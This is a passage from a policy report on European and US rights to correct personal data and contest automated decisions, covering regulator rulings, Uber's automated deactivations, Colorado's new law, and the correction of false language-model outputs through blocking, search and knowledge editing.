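Both women would also have to know that the inference exists. According to Häuselmann and Custers, an organisation that collects data directly from someone generally doesn't have to tell her which specific conclusions it later draws from that data. She can request a copy of her data, and the CJEU has held that this includes data the organisation generated itself. But they report that organisations often treat inferences as trade secrets and leave them out of the copy.

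### Would a supplementary statement help?

Häuselmann and Custers discuss a proposal by Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu for cases where an organisation has good reasons to reject a correction. The organisation would keep the person's version beside its own and take both into account.

Adding a note could work where an employee reads the file. Someone handling the insurance claim would see "angry" next to the customer's note that she had been frightened, and could take that into account. A note works even better in Silva Gomes's example of the debt proceedings, because the missing fact completes the record and is easy to check. But a scoring model that takes anger as a number between 0 and 1 can't use a written note unless somebody builds a way to process it.

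A statement does less about the other two problems. The applicant could write that she is a reliable borrower, but her estimated risk of default would still be 30 percent. She also could not write a statement about an inference she had never heard of. Häuselmann and Custers also object that it is unclear what an organisation must do with a statement. Silva Gomes points out that Article 16 provides for statements only where data are incomplete, and that the organisation initially decides what is relevant.

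A note that the data are in dispute may be more useful, because an outside lender would at least learn that the debt was in doubt. According to a European handbook on data protection law cited by Silva Gomes, people can ask for such a note while a court or public authority decides whether the data are correct. Until then, the organisation must not present the data as correct, particularly to others.

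Häuselmann and Custers propose shifting the burden of proof, so that an organisation would have to change a contested inference as requested or stop using it unless it could show that its own interests should prevail. This would help people who can't prove a prediction wrong, but the test weighs interests rather than accuracy. A bank might be allowed to keep an inaccurate score because it needs some way to assess borrowers. It might also have to remove an accurate but unfavourable score because its interest was weak. A better rule would require the organisation to show that the inference was accurate enough for its purpose, with evidence of how accurate such inferences are for similar people.

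### What regulators have done

Someone whose request fails can complain to a national regulator for free. Two Swedish decisions show what may follow.

On June 8, 2020, a Klarna customer asked the payment company to change the email address linked to his card. Klarna said it couldn't change the address on a card it had already issued, because it used the address to verify his identity, and that he would have to order a new card. He believed a new card would hurt his credit score. He asked again on July 16, and Klarna changed the address on his outstanding invoices but not on the card. The same day, he asked it to cancel the card and delete all his data.

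He complained in Germany, and the case went to Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, because Klarna is a Swedish company. IMY's *Final decision pursuant to Article 60 under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) found that Klarna had broken Articles 12 and 16. A thief who can change an email address may be able to take over an account, so Klarna had good reason to check who was asking. But IMY held that a company can't escape its duties through the design of its own systems.

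IMY reprimanded Klarna in January 2024, about three years and seven months after the first request, but did not fine it. IMY considered the breach minor because it concerned one person's data and Klarna had explained its refusal and offered an alternative.

The other company, Resursforum, received a request for rectification on June 21, 2022, and refused it 24 days later without giving a reason or mentioning the right to complain. The person complained in Denmark. Resursforum admitted both omissions and told IMY that it had introduced new routines. In October 2023, 16 months after the request, IMY reprimanded the company in *Decisions following supervision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023) for failing to explain its refusal, but didn't order it to provide an explanation. The decision doesn't identify the disputed data, and IMY never ruled on whether they were wrong.

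IMY counted it in both companies' favor that the breach affected only one person. Most rectification requests concern one person's data, so if affecting only one person makes a breach minor, companies will seldom be fined for refusing these requests.

A company whose records are bad enough can be fined, though the fine may be for a different breach. Enforcement Tracker's *Credit agency* summarises a 2022 case in which Berlin's regulator fined a credit agency that had stored 27 false addresses and 13 false birth dates for one person for more than two years. The agency corrected them only after the person asked to see the data. The summary cites only Article 15, the right of access, and notes that the agency answered the request late, so the fine may have been for the delay rather than the 40 errors.

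The EDPB, a board of Europe's data protection regulators, keeps a register of decisions in cross-border cases. It lists both Swedish decisions under Article 16, although the one about Resursforum found a breach only of Article 12. Counting these entries would therefore overestimate how often regulators rule on a correction. A Berlin decision from September 2022, which the EDPB lists under Articles 12 and 16, also ended in a reprimand.

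The GDPR lets regulators order an organisation to correct data, not just reprimand it. The register includes two cases from 2024 about access to data in which IMY, the Swedish regulator, issued compliance orders. IMY may have seen no point in ordering Klarna to change the email address on a card the customer had asked it to cancel. But that doesn't explain why IMY didn't order Resursforum to reconsider the request, or at least to give reasons for refusing it.

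The campaign group noyb has taken IMY to court over its handling of complaints. It argues that a regulator must investigate every complaint and remedy every breach, and accuses IMY of acting as if it could choose when to do so. noyb says that until a November 2023 ruling by Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, IMY did not accept that complainants could appeal against its decisions. The group is a party to the dispute, but the Resursforum decision supports its complaint, because IMY found a breach and did not undo its effect on the person.

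A few decisions can't show how often rectification fails, because a company that fixes an address on the day someone asks never appears in a regulator's register. Such corrections may be most of what the right achieves. Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (2026) reports a record 45 percent rise in complaints to Ireland's regulator, but that figure alone doesn't show how many people wanted something corrected or how many succeeded.

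Klarna's customer needed a new email address on his card in the summer of 2020. He gave up after about five weeks, so even a regulator's decision within three months would have come too late for him. The reprimand may help later customers if it led Klarna to change its system. For someone in his position, the one-month deadline and the right to restrict the use of disputed data are the most useful parts of the GDPR, because they apply before a regulator gets involved. But both depend on the organisation complying voluntarily, and neither would have made Klarna's system accept a new address.

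## Which laws let people challenge the automated decision itself?

Correcting a record does not by itself reopen a decision based on it. If a bank refuses a woman a loan and later removes a stranger's debt from her file, it has done what Article 16 of the GDPR requires, but the refusal still stands. She can reapply for the loan, whereas a rejected job applicant may find that someone else now has the job. To get the original decision reconsidered, either of them needs a separate right to challenge it.

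Several laws now give people the right to challenge an automated decision. They differ mainly in how much of the decision a machine must have made for the right to apply, and in what the organisation must do when someone uses it.

### When no human is involved

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

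Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee weighs the application and decides, the applicant can't use Article 22, even if the employee relied on a faulty score. The bank could try to avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm" on every refusal the software produces. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that approach in draft guidance from March 2025, arguing that a human assessor must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). But an applicant seldom knows how long anyone spent on her file, so she will struggle to show that the employee only clicked "confirm".

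### When the score is the decision

Lenders often buy scores from another company, which makes it unclear who decided whether to grant a loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a lender a negative score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

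The CJEU rejected that last argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The CJEU was worried that if only the lender were treated as making a decision, the woman would have a right to an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the company that calculated it.

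The ruling lets people challenge the agency that holds the scoring formula, but a woman who gets SCHUFA to change her score may still have to ask the lender for a new decision. The ruling may also not apply when a lender reads whole applications and treats the score as one factor among many, because it covers only cases where the lender draws strongly on the score.

Article 22 has since come up in several cases about credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under the article, and that two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits.

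### How much the company has to explain

In the other main CJEU case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she might not be able to afford it. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to under Article 15 of the GDPR.

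In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result. It linked this duty to Article 22, because people need to understand a decision before they can contest it.

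That suggestion comes close to what-if access, but a company that chooses which changes to report can leave out the one input that is false. An applicant would do better to request a copy of her data at the same time, which Article 15 also allows, and compare it with the changes the company reports.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU found that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR. In the Houston teachers' case, by contrast, the US court left the scoring company's trade secrets protected and looked to the school district's policy for a remedy. The European approach lets a regulator or court test whether the secrecy is justified,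 but the person seeking access has to start a dispute first.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. The case began in France, where 171 drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

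CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the Uber deactivations that counted as automated: temporary ones that followed a suspicion of fraud, and temporary or permanent ones that followed low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in any of these decisions, and that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and the authority says Uber has since stopped it.

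A right to correct data would have been little use to many of these drivers. For instance, Uber's systems flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If a driver takes a longer route because a road is closed, the location data and fare are accurate, and only the inference of fraud is wrong. He needs someone to listen to his explanation. A driver whose passengers rated him unfairly has a similar problem, because the file correctly records their ratings.

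Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told DutchNews it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did.

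Part of the disagreement is about when the review should happen. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. Article 22 allows review afterwards only if one of its exceptions covers the decision. The timing matters to drivers because a successful appeal after two weeks restores a driver's account but not necessarily the income he lost.

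Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, noting that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The fine was about 1.85 percent of that, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

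The drivers receive none of the fine, which came six years after they complained. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The fine may also be reduced or annulled. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled by courts or was still being challenged by companies.

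### Knowing whom to challenge

A person can't contest a decision without knowing who made it. Two Italian rulings of October 7, 2026 concern a woman who worked for Poste Italiane, the postal company, and applied through its portal for a loan from Deutsche Bank, which refused her. In January 2024 she complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that the bank had put her debts and net income on a platform it shared with Poste, where her colleagues could see them.

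The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000, according to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026), Kerry Thornhill's research note on the two rulings. The companies' contracts treated each as processing data on the other's behalf, but the Garante found both responsible in their own right. The companies should therefore have told the applicant in their privacy notices that each would receive her data.

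These rulings were about privacy notices. The Garante did not find that a machine had refused the loan, and did not discuss Article 22 or whether the woman got adequate reasons. But the case shows how little an applicant may see. By the bank's account, applicants learn only the outcome, through Poste, and the credit analysis is shared only between the two companies. An applicant who knew only about Poste would send her objection to a company that had not made the decision. Both companies also erased the woman's data during the investigation, at her request. An applicant who wanted to contest the refusal would have lost the file she needed.

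### Laws that cover partly automated decisions

Newer EU laws avoid some of the argument over "solely." The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. If a lender's assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing, even if an employee is added at the end, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. This right is more useful than Article 22 for the woman with the stranger's debt, because once her file is corrected, she can seek a new decision about the same loan.

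The Platform Work Directive gives drivers and couriers stronger protection. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

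Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a correction or a review. It covers decisions made using certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, even if the system didn't decide alone. Someone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a borrower covered by the Consumer Credit Directive may rarely need it. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the article's starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the category on which Article 86 depends.

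The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR that month. The new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land says this text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automatic suspensions to run its contracts with drivers, but the change would probably have helped it less against the finding that it had told drivers too little.

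The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits solely automated decisions, which were previously restricted, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement," which should include decisions where an employee only clicks "confirm." A British platform could therefore suspend a driver automatically over his ratings if it offered him a real review afterwards. The GDPR's stricter rule did not stop Uber for at least four years, so whether the UK's approach is worse for drivers depends on how fast the review is.

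### Colorado's right to correct facts

No US federal law gives people a general right to contest automated decisions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law applies when a system's output "materially influenced" the decision, for example by ranking applicants, even if the system did not decide alone. It therefore covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

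Suppose a Colorado lender refuses the woman with the stranger's debt on February 1, 2027. The lender had to tell her beforehand that it would use an automated system, though a prominent notice on its website is enough. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act, the lender then has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the system's role. She can ask for the personal data used, have the false debt corrected, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the refusal. Unlike the GDPR's Article 16, the law combines the right to correct data with a right to request review of the decision.

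Both rights have limits. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog by lawyers who advise lenders, people can correct factual errors but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations." The woman could remove the debt, but she could not demand a better score if every fact in her file was right. It will sometimes be hard to tell a fact from an opinion. Under a rule like Colorado's, an agency could refuse to correct the "yes" on question 19 of Glenn Rodríguez's parole assessment by calling it an opinion.

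People who can't correct a score can still ask a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the outcome, and must consider relevant evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. These demanding standards come close to what the Dutch authority wants under Article 22. But a deployer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," which could exclude many people. If a review costs $40 in staff time and the lender expects to make $30 on a $500 loan, the lender may say that reviewing the refusal isn't commercially reasonable. That would be much harder to argue for a mortgage. People seeking the smallest loans would then have the least protection, even though they may need the money for something as important as keeping a car running.

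The lawyers at Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor object that human review of lending decisions is unworkable and counterproductive for fair lending. They don't explain the second point, but reviewers who make exceptions may well treat similar applicants differently. One answer would be to let the lender rerun the corrected file first and bring in a person only if the applicant still objects. That would settle the stranger's debt without human review, and staff could spend their time on cases where the facts aren't in dispute.

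Uber's drivers might get little from the Colorado law. It covers employment decisions that may create an employer–employee relationship, and platforms usually treat drivers as self-employed. It also excludes fraud-detection systems, at least those that do nothing else.

Trade secrets can limit what people learn. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's bill *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) let a deployer withhold trade secrets as long as it told the person it was doing so. Unlike the CJEU, the bill did not require the deployer to show the secret to a regulator or court first.

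The state attorney general must adopt rules on the 30-day notices by January 1, 2027, and issued an interim draft on October 6, 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill summarises a comment filed on the draft later that month. Thornhill argues that telling a job applicant the employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to check. If the notice said that the system had found four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she could dispute either number or what counted as relevant. Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for records of what the reviewer considered, because without them nobody can tell whether the reviewer examined the case or just clicked through it.

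Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person whose lender ignores her request can complain to that office but can't sue under this law. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must generally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. Enforcement may also start late, because in a lawsuit over the 2024 version, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until the rules were final and the court had ruled on a request to block it.

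### Are hiring scores consumer reports?

Two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to win a right to dispute hiring scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the much older law behind US credit-report disputes. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. They argue in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* that its assessments are consumer reports under the act. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that they accuse Eightfold of collecting social media profiles, location data and online activity, and of labelling people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications.

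If they are right, applicants would gain a chance to object before the decision, which Article 22 and Colorado's law don't offer. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights. The applicant could then dispute errors with Eightfold, and could sue either company if it broke the law.

The case depends partly on where Eightfold gets its data. The plaintiffs claim the company scrapes online sources, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Eightfold says that it uses data applicants choose to submit and data its customers authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an applicant might be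 able to correct a wrong job title on her profile without ever seeing the score calculated from it.

In April 2026 Eightfold asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a reporting agency, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. Few people would call the result a consumer report if an employer analysed the same applications with its own software, but that comparison works only if Eightfold adds no outside information. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) says the plaintiffs' argument gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as dates and job titles, to producing scores and inferences about a person.

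Earlier rulings from the same federal district, the Northern District of California, give Eightfold some support. A 2015 decision held that LinkedIn's "Reference Searches," which helped employers find people who had worked with a candidate, were not consumer reports (Mintz, 2015). In *Skiles v. Tesla, Inc.*, the court dismissed a claim about a marketing score that Experian had supplied to Tesla. Neither case is very close to this one, because LinkedIn's feature did not rate the candidate and Experian's score used aggregate data, whereas Eightfold allegedly scores each job applicant. In 2024, the CFPB took a broad view of the Act's role in hiring, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

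Critics also argue that courts shouldn't stretch a decades-old law to cover AI. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) says the matter belongs to legislators. Congress wrote the Act with files and background checks in mind, but it defined a consumer report by the information's subject and purpose, not by the technology behind it. The main question was still open when Mills (2026) reviewed the case in October 2026 in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

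Even if the plaintiffs win, the Act would give applicants only limited ways to challenge a decision. It lets people dispute information, but it is unclear how anyone would prove that "introvert" is false. It doesn't require a reporting agency to disclose risk scores or predictors when someone asks for their file, so an applicant would probably have to get the score from the employer. It also doesn't require an employer that receives a corrected report to reconsider the applicant.

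### The laws compared

The Consumer Credit Directive and the Colorado law come closest to what the woman with the stranger's debt needs, because both let her ask for a new decision even if an employee signed the refusal. The Platform Work Directive has the shortest deadlines but protects only platform workers. In the EU and the UK, people can use their general data protection rights alongside the more specific laws.

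| Law | Notice | Access to inputs | Correction | Review of the decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | That the organisation makes solely automated decisions, and their logic | Copy of personal data and an explanation, on request | Inaccurate personal data | Human intervention and a right to contest, for solely automated decisions under the contract and consent exceptions | Regulators, courts, compensation claims |
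| EU Consumer Credit Directive | After a refusal, that the lender used automated processing and how to contest it | Explanation of the assessment; data through the GDPR | Through the GDPR | Lender reviews the assessment and the decision on request | National authorities |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect | Explanation of the decision; data through the GDPR | Through the GDPR | Human makes the decision; reply to a review request within two weeks | National authorities and courts |
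| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Separate duty in the Act to tell people about high-risk systems | System's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None | National authorities |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about solely automated decisions | Through UK data protection law | Through UK data protection law | Human intervention and a right to contest, for solely automated decisions | Regulator and courts |
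| Colorado SB 26-189 | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Personal data used, on request | Facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Human review where commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | After a refusal; for jobs, a copy of the report beforehand | Copy of the file, usually without scores | Disputed items, usually within 30 days | None | Federal and state agencies, private lawsuits |

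## Can false information about a person be corrected inside a language model?

The laws covered so far mostly assume that false information about a person is stored in a file. A language model, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can produce false claims about people without any such file. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives the results of an investigation into this problem by the federal privacy regulator and three provincial ones. According to the office's full report, OpenAI's policies let organisations use ChatGPT to support decisions about jobs and essential government services, provided a human reviews them. If a recruiter asks ChatGPT about an applicant and gets a false answer, that answer becomes an input to the decision, and the applicant has no record to dispute.

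### No entry to amend

A language model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The finished model has no separate record for each person. When someone asks for a politician's date of birth, it calculates a probable answer using a large number of weights. No single weight holds the date, so nobody can correct it the way a clerk can change a balance in a credit file from $3,000 to zero.

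A model can give a false answer about a person either because its training text contained the falsehood, for instance in a forum post, or because it learned little about the name and generated a plausible biography that nobody ever wrote. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on regulating such errors, points out that the GDPR's right to rectification presumes a specific, traceable error, and that generated text rarely contains one.

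It is hard even to find out which kind of error it is. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models, and later complained to the Dutch regulator about the answer. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the case. According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said it had no index of its training text by person. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. The complainant didn't reply to the Commission's last letter, and the Commission recorded the dispute as resolved.

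### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The campaign group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI about false output. It filed the first in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that OpenAI refused to correct the date, arguing that it could only block data on certain prompts. Blocking would have left the false date in the system.

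noyb filed that complaint in Austria. The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then concluded in September 2024 that the case wasn't its alone to decide. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows that a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator had it by January 2025. It was still pending about 19 months after filing, with no later step recorded.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure and has never been accused of a crime. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the complaint noyb (2025) filed for him, the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. When he contacted OpenAI, he got a template reply.

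noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, so that it gave accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine. It addressed the complaint to OpenAI's American company because it expected little from Ireland, and argued that the Dublin office mostly did sales work and had no real say over the model. Norway sent the case to Ireland anyway. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed it as pending, and the last entry in its log was from June 2025.

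### Why a Rome court annulled Italy's fine

Ireland's role also determined the outcome of the most prominent European case against OpenAI. In November 2024, Italy's Garante fined the company €15 million. It accused OpenAI of failing to report a data breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, telling people too little about how it used their data, not checking users' ages, and not running a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered. None of these charges concerned correcting false output, so the fine would not have settled Holmen's case even if it had stood.

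The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the order on March 18, 2026, because the Garante was no longer the right authority to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a single establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator in that country. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its case. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the whole case to Ireland. Instead, the Garante passed on only the breaches it considered continuing and kept those it considered complete. The court found no legal basis for this split, and objected that it would force a judge to examine the breaches before knowing who had the power to rule on them.

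The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether the company had broken the law. But the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled order as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The court noted that other national regulators can still take provisional measures in urgent cases. However, a lasting order requiring OpenAI to correct information will normally have to come from Ireland.

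### Blocking

The simplest remedy is to filter the model's output without changing the model. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when someone asks for a correction, it checks that the information is about that person and that the model got it wrong. If it can't correct the error, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers.

Blocking everything a chatbot says about a person would suit Holmen quite well, since a private person loses little by it, but it would be a bad way to remove a public figure's wrong birthday. OpenAI has since built a tool that blocks single details about public figures. It would stop the wrong date from appearing but wouldn't, by itself, supply the right one.

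Blocking also depends on identifying the person. OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, which it often can't do for someone with a common name. The Canadian regulators considered this a gap and found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to correct their information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models the regulators examined. A filter also works only where someone runs it. Meta publishes models that anyone can download, and noyb points out that the company can hardly recall or update those copies.

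### Supplying the facts by search

A chatbot can also look a person up before answering. It adds the documents it finds to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. OpenAI says it now handles some correction requests by making ChatGPT more likely to search the web when a prompt is about the person concerned.

Web search seems to have helped Holmen. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports that the murder story stopped appearing after an update, and that noyb attributes the change to web search. Holmen and noyb still worry that the model retains the false story. That matters if someone uses the model without search, and the Canadian regulators called search only a partial answer because it isn't always switched on.

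Unlike the other remedies, retrieval gives people something like a file to correct. If ChatGPT cites a web page with the wrong birthday, the public figure can see where the error comes from and ask the site to fix it. Retrieval helps less when there is no accurate page about the person. It can also reduce privacy. In the regulators' tests, GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it.

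A model also doesn't always follow the right document. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions for which a search returned one correct document, one outdated one and one deliberately misleading one. The model answered about 59 percent correctly. Most real searches would be easier, but people with a persistent false story about them online may face something similar.

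### Editing the weights

Knowledge editing comes closest to a real correction. Researchers write a fact as a triple, such as (politician, born on, May 3), and change the weights so that the model gives May 5 instead. One common approach, locate-then-edit, looks for the weights most responsible for the old answer and then calculates a small change to them.

After a good edit, the model should give the new date however the question is phrased. It should also use that date to work out related facts, such as the politician's age at her first election. Its answers about other people should stay the same.

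*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this more strictly than earlier studies that reported near-perfect edits. The researchers let the models write full answers and had another model judge whether the meaning was right. The table gives scores out of 100 for an 8-billion-weight reasoning model after a series of edits. ROME is an older editing method and AlphaEdit is a newer one. SCR leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the new facts from a separate store.

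| Method | Same question | Rephrased question | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90 | 90 | 45 |

AlphaEdit did better on an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring 69 on the same question and 56 on rephrasings, but still only 9 on related facts. A model edited this way to correct a politician's birthday would often still give the wrong age. An edited reasoning model could also start with the new answer and then return to the old one as it reasoned.

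SCR's task was easier than a web search because its store held the corrected facts and no competing pages. SCR also makes each answer slower. Even so, no editing method outperformed it in any condition Ren and colleagues report.

They also offer an explanation for the damage. A model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can vary in thousands of directions. An edit shifts those numbers a little in many directions. The damage depends on the ratio R = |c|/s, where c is the shift in a given direction and s is the usual size of the signal there. A shift of 0.01 is 1 percent of the signal where s is 1, but ten times the signal where s is 0.001. The models have many directions with very weak signals. In the worst case, every edit shifts the numbers the same way, so R is 1,000 times as large after 1,000 edits as after one.

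Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is mixed. For an editing method called MEMIT, larger values of R were strongly associated with less reliable edits (a correlation of −0.96). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

Anand provides the clearest evidence that many edits can damage a model. After 1,000 edits in a row, three of the five combinations of model and editing method scored no better than random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All three still passed the usual check of whether the edited facts had changed, so a company that ran only that check would miss the damage.

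A gentler method left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75 percent. But accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent in the test with conflicting documents, which covered only facts that nobody had edited. The editing itself seems to be responsible, because random changes of the same size did almost no harm on a related measure of how well the model's confidence matched its choice of evidence. A thousand corrections would not be many for a chatbot used worldwide. If this result holds for larger models, editing the weights for some people would make search a less reliable remedy for everyone else.

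Some newer methods look more durable. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports the best scores on all five of its measures after 10,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight model. Those measures test whether edits work and leave other answers unchanged, but not how the model handles conflicting documents. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also warns that standard tests contain too few negative cases, so a model can pass by learning a shortcut. Asking whether the new fact is true or false can expose this, because the model can't answer by repeating the edited words. Until the newer methods pass tests like these, their results show that an edit can last, but not that the model will use the corrected fact properly.

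### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model further so that it behaves as if certain text had never been in its training data. It typically makes the unwanted text less probable and is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. It is best suited to text the model has memorised, such as a false accusation on a website.

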